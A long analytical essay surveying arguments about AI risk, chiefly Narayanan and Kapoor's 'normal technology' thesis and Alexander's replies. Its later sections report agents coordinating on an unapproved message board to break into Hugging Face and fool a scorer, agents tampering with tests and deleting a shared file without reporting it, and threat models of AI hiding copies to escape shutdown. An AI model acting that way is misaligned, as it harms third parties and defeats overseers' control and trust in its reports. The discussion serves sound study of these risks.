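Human rulers with AI may need fewer allies too. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) argues that motors replaced human muscles while electric circuits made human minds more useful. Large organisations hired huge numbers of people to process information, which created a literate middle class that may have helped democracy spread. AI can replace those people, so a few directors could run even larger organisations. A dictator with fewer employees has fewer people who can refuse his orders, which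 weakens one of Hanson's main safeguards against both humans and AIs.

Rapid change could both weaken and strengthen the deterrents to a seizure by AIs. Hanson accepts that an economy dominated by AIs might put living people through changes that would otherwise take thousands of years, and courts could hardly keep up. Punishment deters less if a seizure can succeed before anyone responds. But rapid progress would also make each generation of AIs obsolete sooner, and an AI that could not count on upgrades would have more reason to worry about the precedent it was setting.

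### How parity can support more fear

Two things being alike does not settle whether to fear both or neither, as in the dispute over genetic information. Carlsmith supposes for the sake of argument that Hanson is right that human values, even without AI, will drift until our descendants create a world that is worthless to us. Someone who cares about the future would then have a reason to control it more.

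Hanson answers by asking whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not make their descendants more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad of theirs too. He would ask whether the Greeks themselves would have been glad of the change, after reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily defend change this way, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with it. Carlsmith is still uncomfortable with controlling what future people value, and he thinks people who want to control the values of AIs should share some of that discomfort.

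David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who used to lead a team at Anthropic, has a broader fear of this kind. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he argued that humans could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully served its operators, because economic and other pressures would push humans aside. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. Hanson would recognise these social forces, but they leave Duvenaud more alarmed about AI.

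In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, a later interview with The Trajectory, Hanson warns that humanity is losing its ability to adapt. Unless it radically changes course, he expects the present world order to collapse and a more adaptive civilisation to replace it. He therefore accepts that cultural change carries dangers, but denies that AI deserves a special place among them.

### A sudden leap by one system

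Hanson treats differently one scenario, which he and Yudkowsky call "foom". In it, a single AI suddenly finds a way to improve itself, overpowers humanity and every other AI, and kills us because its values have changed. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* he lists three ways this differs from being displaced by human descendants. The successor would be made of metal and mathematics, the change would be much faster, and a single AI would be less likely than a whole world to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts the first matters much. The third is an important concession, because the workers in his example leave the retirees alone partly because they fear a later coalition. An AI that had defeated everyone would have no such fear.

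Hanson doubts the scenario because most innovation comes in many small steps. He thinks few advances are sudden, improve a wide range of abilities or stay secret within one project, let alone all three. He also doubts that a capable AI would naturally become an agent or radically change its values, or that owners who test it heavily would fail to notice. In the Quillette essay he puts the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1 per cent.

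Assadi makes the same exception. He puts the risk of something like extinction or human slavery at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI that could meet all its own needs and so would have no reason to respect anyone's property. But some people fear an AI takeover without expecting a sudden leap. Kokotajlo gives Christiano as an example, and complains that Hanson has not said which of their premises he rejects.

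## Narayanan and Kapoor's objection: AI as normal technology

Hanson compares AI systems with people and organisations, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they criticise both people who expect utopia and people who expect disaster for treating AI as something like a separate species. They think AI could matter as much as electricity did, but they expect its effects to take decades and expect people to stay in control.

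By calling AI normal, Narayanan and Kapoor mean that today's AI is a tool, that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that people should treat it as one. An advocate of treating AI as uniquely dangerous can accept the first claim and reject the others, as Buterin does when he argues from the trend. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They exclude military AI, which they think needs separate analysis.

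### Speed limits from invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages:

- Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns the methods into products.
- Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads, and it may require changes to firms, customs and laws.

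Different constraints limit the speed of each stage. Invention can slow down when researchers concentrate on the same ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Innovation is slow where mistakes could do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because developers couldn't let the cars crash without limit as they learned.

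Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The main evidence about diffusion is the economic historian Paul David's study of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who electrified saw little improvement until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms had to work out these changes by experiment.

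Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be even slower where lives are at stake. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting cases that someone had already noticed. Failures like this are one reason hospitals and courts still mostly rely on simple statistical formulas for high-stakes predictions.

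These points are about how quickly AI changes the economy. They would not reassure someone who fears a single system acting alone, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about control.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge, tools and technology allow them to alter the planet's climate. In that sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, takes its title from this distinction between intelligence and power.

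Narayanan and Kapoor then break the fear of AI into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who expect superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to align powerful systems with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

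Suppose a company uses an AI system to check invoices. The system may understand banking well enough to empty the company's accounts, but it cannot do so if it can only read the invoices and a separate program makes the payments. Pinker denies that such a system would want the money. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not depend on what the system wants, because it relies on the system's lack of access.

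The weak point in this argument is that a capable system might obtain access that nobody gave it. A system good enough at hacking could break into the payment program, and a persuasive one could talk an employee into sharing a password. Capability and power are different, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but their policy works only if people can stop a capable system from gaining power they didn't give it.

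### Why they do not rely on alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that alignment training has made language models less offensive and easier to sell. They doubt that it can be the main defence against misuse, because whether a task is harmful depends on facts the model may not have. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving away a password can ask for a persuasive email, and the model has no way to distinguish the request from a marketer's. Access to the user's personal data could help, but it would break the security principle of "least privilege", under which every part of a system gets only the access it needs. They would put the defences in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training instead.

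For AI systems in general, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods from older branches of engineering. Auditors can test a system before its release, monitors can watch it in use, and circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Designers can make its actions reversible, and a simpler, more reliable AI can oversee a more capable one. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person would end up approving decisions without scrutiny or the company would lose out to a less careful rival. They expect markets to favour good control because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, and they want regulation where markets fail.

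The email example depends on the system lacking information about someone else's plans, so it doesn't carry over to misalignment, where the harmful aim is the system's own. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give other reasons for not worrying much about catastrophic misalignment. One is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it anything important to do.

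Like Pinker's argument from testing, this doesn't address a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine a system's insides, use other AI systems to look for deception, and place further defences outside the system in case these checks miss it. These are real advantages, but their value depends on how well people can read a model's internal workings, and Amodei worried that those workings are opaque.

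Narayanan and Kapoor also note that training a system to maximise a single score over a long period is notorious for producing misalignment. A program trained this way to race boats learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, because that earned more points than finishing the race. They expect such systems to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. That is plausible for the boat, but a system could also find a way to score highly that is effective and harmful.

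### How much the thesis claims

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to correct several misreadings of their alternative to exceptionalism. They meant that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies divide into normal and abnormal ones and AI belongs in the first group. They called this a very weak claim and said it seems almost tautological to readers who share it. They added that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. If so, a view's seeming obvious is no evidence that it is true.

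By default, Narayanan and Kapoor expect patterns such as slow diffusion to hold for AI unless there is specific evidence that they will not. An advocate can accept this default and offer the five criteria as that evidence. The objection is therefore not quite a charge of special pleading, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't show that advocates apply a criterion to AI and waive it for gene editing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own thesis has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, AI affects the world only when people use it, and institutions can influence that use. Yudkowsky could agree, since he wants institutions to stop a certain kind of AI from being built. On the strong reading, many of the limits on AI lie outside it, in laws, firms and the physical world, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. The guide includes this stronger claim in its summary of the thesis.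 Advocates dispute the stronger claim, which isn't close to a tautology.

The guide also divides the thesis into an economic claim and a safety claim. The economic claim is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety claim is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. Since the arguments for the two claims hardly overlap, a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

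### Alexander's six objections

Scott Alexander wrote the most detailed reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), for the group that published *AI 2027*. He attributes six theses to Narayanan and Kapoor and disputes them all:

1. Advanced AI will be slow to diffuse.
2. There are strict speed limits to AI progress.
3. Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
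4. Control without alignment is enough.
5. One can set "speculative" risks apart and give them low priority.
6. There is no need to prepare for risks that are not yet close.

On diffusion, Alexander says that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may hesitate for years over a sepsis tool, but he cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that such figures are little help in understanding what people do with AI. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal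 Technology Adoption*, has since told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

Alexander has a better argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies know how to use their own models and face little regulation when they do. If AI speeds up their research enough, it won't matter that the average factory is decades behind in adopting AI. He also objects to leaving out the military, because it buys its most advanced AI from the same civilian companies and because military rivalry is a large part of any race with China.

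He argues against the proposed speed limits on AI by pointing out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars may have needed two decades only because their software learned much less from each mile than a person does, and future systems may learn more. A reader of the essay was not convinced, because a learner driver may be drawing on skills of balance and movement that evolved over millions of years. Either explanation could account for how quickly the teenager learns, so the example shows that learning doesn't have to be slow, but not how soon machines will learn faster.

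The sixth dispute is partly about Alexander's guess at a timetable. Narayanan and Kapoor gave none, but they wrote that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have usefully predicted electricity. Alexander infers a delay of perhaps 50 to 100 years, and replies that people today wish earlier generations had dealt with antibiotic resistance and housing shortages before they became severe. Those problems were easier to foresee than electricity was in 1780. Preparing early for AI is worthwhile to the extent that people can tell now what would help. The two sides agree on much of this, including transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Alexander counts Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75 per cent allies.

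### Control against a much stronger opponent

Alexander accepts that control is useful while AI is close to human ability, since it gives people time to find something better, but he doubts that it would keep working. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who says that a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will. Alexander compares Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to choosing a secure website, and his own to making sure that Mossad doesn't want to kill you.

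The joke has a serious point about the assumptions behind ordinary security. A company that filters its email assumes that the filter isn't plotting against it, that attackers have limited resources, and that the police and courts will still be there after an attack. A misaligned superintelligence could violate all of these assumptions. Intelligence agencies face a milder version of the problem, so they investigate their employees' loyalty as well as securing their computers.

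But besides relying on loyalty, intelligence agencies restrict what each employee can see, because vetting sometimes fails. This is the principle of least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Good control and good alignment each limit the damage if the other fails. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan later described alignment as one part of a broad portfolio of defences. That position is easier to defend than relying on control alone, though they still wanted resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, to become central.

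Whether control could be enough without alignment depends on how much more capable AI becomes than the people and machines controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor say it won't become much more capable than them.

### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Pinker, deny that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale, and they think comparisons of intelligence between species are poorly defined. They also find no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

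Alexander answers the first argument with a spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), which uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, it may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

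This is a good reply to the complaint about definitions. A concept can be vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones, and advocates fear an extreme case. But the reply doesn't answer the argument about people working with AI, which would hold even if everyone agreed on a scale. If people always work with the best AI, a gap like the one between Mozart and the shrew might never open.

That argument has two weaknesses. First, a person working with an AI improves the result only by adding something, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than let the program choose the moves. They think few important tasks are like chess, and they offer their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as a test. Second, people gain from an AI partner only if it is on their side, and Alexander fears a world in which every advanced system is misaligned.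 In one branch of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on an AI to defend them against the other country's AI, and the two AIs make a deal with each other.

He also argues that much of the danger would remain without superintelligence. AI systems only as capable as the most brilliant humans could still run many times faster, and companies could make as many copies as they liked. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people would have the same systems to help with defence, but that again depends on whether the systems would work for people or against them.

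### Their answer that he talks past them

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer Alexander point by point because they think he mostly talks past them. Their best example is his argument that evolution on the African savannah was unlikely to have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. They had never claimed that biology sets the limit on human ability. They hold that people owe their abilities to their tools, so they would not expect a time traveller from the savannah to predict elections.

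They are right about that passage. But Alexander also described how statistical methods and software have improved human forecasting since the 1980s, which is an argument about tools. The guide doesn't address his comparison with espionage or his criticism of "speculative" risk, neither of which depends on a biological view of intelligence.

Their other example is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. Alexander expects it within two to ten years and thinks it would remove the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They had barely discussed it, because they think the obstacles that matter lie outside the AI systems. For example, a better design doesn't by itself give an AI a hospital's permission to treat patients. Yet in a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement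 arrives. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

This brings the two sides closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Alexander expects growth too fast for people to keep up with, not a discontinuity in the strict sense. He compares this growth to a slope on Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. If Narayanan's exception covers growth of that kind, he and Alexander disagree more about whether it will happen than about what would follow.

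### "Speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They define a risk as speculative if we don't know whether its true value is zero and research could tell us. The asteroid YR4 posed such a risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course already determined whether it would hit, and further measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation won't reveal how the future will turn out.

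Alexander thinks the distinction is incoherent. Someone who knew the entire future would put the chance of nuclear war at 0 or 100 per cent too. Ordinary forecasters have no objective figure to find either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. Some facts that would change the estimate, such as whether a leader is planning an invasion, are already settled but hidden.

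The distinction is a matter of degree, but it can still be useful. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units and preventing it would cost 2. In the first case, the danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and, if real, a 50 per cent chance of causing the disaster. In the second, the danger is certainly real and has a 5 per cent chance of causing the disaster. The overall risk is 5 per cent in both cases, so the expected loss is 5 units and prevention is worthwhile. Now suppose a study costing 0.1 units could reveal whether the danger is real. In the first case, doing the study and paying for prevention only if the danger is real would cost 0.3 units on average ($0.1 + 0.1 \times 2$). In the second case, the study would not help, because the danger is already known to be real.

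If a risk is speculative, we should therefore do research before anything expensive, but we shouldn't care less about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor do want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. The calculation also assumes that the research will finish in time. Astronomers could be confident of that with an asteroid due in 2032, but nobody knows when superintelligence might arrive.

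Alexander's example of acting too late is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan, from "base-raters", who thought that very bad outcomes were rare and that the world was hard to model. The base-raters were wrong, though their method was respectable. Alexander admits that other alarms, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, proved unfounded. He asks only that people who are very uncertain about a danger not act as if they were certain of safety.

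He also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a double standard. They object that estimates of AI catastrophe rest on no precise model and no useful set of past cases, but they worry that AI will erode social trust, for which there is no precise model either. They have a partial defence, since technology has disrupted society before, as when the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and inequality, while no machine has ever taken over. Precedent makes a harm easier to estimate, but an unprecedented harm isn't necessarily unlikely.

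### Points at which people could intervene

If AI has to pass through many stages before it can do great harm, people should have many chances to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, published before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reconstruct a popular argument of this kind. A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints:

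- People would have to build it.
- They would have to give up control of the resources it needs.
- They would have to automate the whole economy.
- They would have to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They would have to fail to switch it off.

The argument is that people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at each checkpoint. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made the last step of this argument in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was himself warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly from malicious use.

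Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence is built offer little protection. If it could hack into military networks and trade on financial markets, it wouldn't need anyone to give it weapons or money. It would expect people to try to switch it off, so it could hide copies of itself elsewhere or become so entangled with the power grid that shutting it down would do serious damage. This reply assumes the definition of superintelligence that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, so it won't persuade them.

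Their objection to the first checkpoint doesn't depend on that definition. People can stop before building something dangerous only if they recognise that they are about to build it and everyone agrees to stop. Models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI, and no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues ask why companies would show more restraint when more money was at stake.

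Narayanan and Kapoor count more checkpoints than the popular argument does, because they include every auditor, regulator, customer and security team that stands between a model and its effects. Adding checkpoints helps only if they fail independently. If ten independent checkpoints each had an even chance of catching a dangerous system, it would get past them all about once in a thousand times ($0.5^{10}$). But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the system can deceive all of them, it will get through at least 20 per cent of the time, however many there are. A defence that works whether or not the system is honest, such as denying it access to the payment program, helps more than another test of its behaviour.

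### What an exception would license

In Part IV of the essay, on policy, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, since the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. It would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all. Their deeper worry is that guarding against superintelligence means concentrating control over AI, when guarding against terrorists, monopolies and authoritarian governments often requires spreading it.

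Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Alexander asks whether they apply this principle consistently, since they also want governments to stop AI from entrenching discrimination, and he doubts that this policy would pass the same test. One can support their policies without sharing their view of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their thesis deeply wrong but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down an abnormal technology would leave those who use it for defense behind those who use it to attack.

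The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the economic half of the thesis but rejects the safety half. In May 2026 he noted that economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and pay and employment were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked easy to automate. But he argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee. He contrasts it with cars, which changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses. He thinks these unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary regulation, including rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

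Kapoor and Narayanan answered him that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They begin by conceding that slow diffusion holds back the economic effects of AI but not its misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a firm before doing harm. The same must be true of a misaligned AI that attacks on its own. Their case for safety therefore has to rest on whether defenders can keep up.

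They then give three marks of an extraordinary intervention, which they intend for any powerful technology:

1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harms that people expect but have not seen.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure needs more justification the more of these marks it has. None of them rules a measure out.

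Kapoor and Narayanan test the idea on older cases. The American government once feared that encryption would help criminals. It restricted exports, proposed back doors that would let officials read private messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a senator proposed to criminalise the distribution of any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. By contrast, when terrorists used dynamite widely, the public accepted a large expansion of government surveillance.

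The table applies the three marks to these cases and to two ways of licensing AI models. The scores are illustrative, since Kapoor and Narayanan do not score the cases.

| Measure | Precautionary | Burdens people not responsible | Bypasses normal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls and back doors for encryption | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| First draft of the 1995 bill on bomb instructions | Partly | Yes | No |
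| Surveillance after dynamite attacks | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Licences for AI models, by emergency order | Yes | Depends on the harm | Yes |
| Licences for AI models, by act of Congress | Yes | Depends on the harm | No |

The standard is neutral between technologies. It doesn't mention AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan include a case in which society accepted more government power. They are less consistent about export controls, which they treat as overreach for encryption but as a "modest" step for AI chips. This could be justified, since the encryption rules affected what a programmer could publish, while chip controls restrict a physical product. But that difference isn't among the three marks, so deciding a case requires judgement beyond the marks.

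The standard is stricter for some kinds of harm than for others. If the first accident could be unrecoverable, as advocates fear, every useful measure against it will be precautionary. Thompson or Yudkowsky can accept that precautionary measures carry a higher burden of proof and argue that the danger is large enough to meet it. Precaution is also part of ordinary government. American regulators supervise medical devices before doctors can use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay cites this supervision as one reason AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

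The second mark fits misuse better than misalignment. When a criminal misuses a model, a ban on its release burdens a company that did not commit the crime. But if a model causes harm that nobody intended, there is no criminal, and the company that trained it is the obvious party to hold responsible. The same licence is therefore a less extraordinary precaution against misalignment, which is what most advocates fear.

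Narayanan and Kapoor would instead strengthen society's defences. Programs that search for software flaws have long outperformed unaided people. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Governments could now pay for similar work in hospitals, schools and power grids, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA. Nuclear controls could rely on restricting enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most.

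Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little so far to build resilience. It needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the American federal government as poor at providing these. If it does not improve, they expect it will be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well.

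## Whether the AI systems of 2026 meet the criteria

The objection that today's AI does not meet the advocates' criteria depends on facts that are changing quickly. Early in 2026, the typical known case of misbehaviour was a single agent altering a programming test so that its own code would pass. In July, hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers. Some of the year's evidence supports the advocates, some supports their critics, and a good deal of it meets a weak reading of a criterion but not a strong one.

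### Agency and the July break-in

On the weak reading, something has agency if it keeps acting without anyone controlling it, in ways its maker did not intend. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, recalls the worm that the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released in November 1988. Within a day it had copied itself onto some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Organisms such as cane toads can also meet this reading. Australian officials released the toads in 1935 to eat beetles, and they have spread across much of the country's north. On the strong reading, something with agency also pursues its own aims against the people in charge of it. People do this, and perhaps so does an octopus that escapes its aquarium, but no earlier machine did.

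In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into practice software. Each exercise specifies one weakness the agent may use, and the agent proves its success by returning a hidden code. Some of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

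They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up an unapproved message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single internal model, which OpenAI describes as a research prototype it did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

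Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. One of the investigators had made the more natural guess that they wanted to steal the answers, as she explains in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right code for any exercise. They concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the codes they already had.

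Wijk and colleagues inferred these motives from the written reasoning, and "wanted" and "concluded" need not mean anything more than that. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that calling such agents rogue is an unhelpful anthropomorphism. That is a fair complaint about the word, but the choice of word doesn't change the problem Hugging Face had.

The break-in goes well beyond the weak reading. Morris wrote every step his worm took, whereas nobody told these agents to attack a company. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90 per cent of those then established on the board quickly joined it. They divided up the work and appointed coordinators, and some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. Nobody had given them a goal of gaining power. They sought access to other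 people's computers in order to pass a test, much as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts. Pinker's remark that only a clueless engineer would build an AI to maximise its power therefore does not address this behaviour.

The agents do not clearly meet the strong reading, though. Their aim came from the exercise OpenAI had set. When Hugging Face locked out the agents still active, those whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues quote mostly assumed it was a fault and waited, or prepared to tell the others that access was gone. The agents that coordinated the attack had already stopped running, so we don't know how they would have responded. The agents' willingness to take risks for each other is harder to trace to the exercise, since taking them often didn't improve an agent's own score. But a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some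 settings, which could explain it.

Hanson doubts that AIs would be natural allies against humans. The July agents are some evidence against him, though they were all trying to beat the same scorer. One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted people to honour it by name.

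Another reader blamed the exercises for the break-in. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs cannot be broken into through the named weakness, and impossible tasks are well known to make agents cheat. The break-in is therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, but it is still good evidence of what they may do under pressure. Employers also set impossible targets, so agents may face similar pressure in ordinary work.

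The investigation also had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates and the questions and could remove confidential material, and some readers refused to call the result independent. The investigators could not run the main model, so they could not test how it would have behaved in other circumstances. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Its analysis may therefore have made the agents seem less deceptive or better coordinated than they were.

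### Narayanan and Kapoor's response

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept that the agents escaped their developer's control, but they treat the break-in mainly as a security failure and write that known control methods would have prevented it. They reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would rather identify particular dangers and defend against each, starting with hacking, which agents can carry out on their own.

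They also acknowledge that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing. These concessions are important because both they and Pinker had relied on testing to catch dangerous systems before anyone gave the systems important work, and in July the harm arose from the testing itself.

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's responses give some support to each side. Heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage at OpenAI on 4 July, prompting an investigation. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents were then using and restarted its tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had set up new boards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the incident. Hugging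 Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the attack, and describes using AI to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Ordinary defences therefore worked at Hugging Face after they had failed at OpenAI.

Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's abilities, but only if companies and governments invest in it. This position is narrower than the claim that AI is a tool and does not seem particularly hard to control. They no longer need to deny that agents break their developers' rules. Their dispute with the advocates is mostly about whether agents can still be controlled as they improve.

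### Concealment and cheating

On the weak reading, something hides its faults if it behaves better in a test than in use. Until 2015, for example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that its engineers had written to recognise an emissions test and cut pollution during it. On the strong reading, a system conceals an aim from its own makers because they would stop it if they knew.

Most of the evidence from 2026 is about AI systems cheating on tasks, which they may do without having any plans beyond the task. This is different from concealing an aim. A system with a concealed aim may do its tasks well, just as a spy who takes a job at a ministry may do the work impeccably for years.

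In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). One agent that had to free shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

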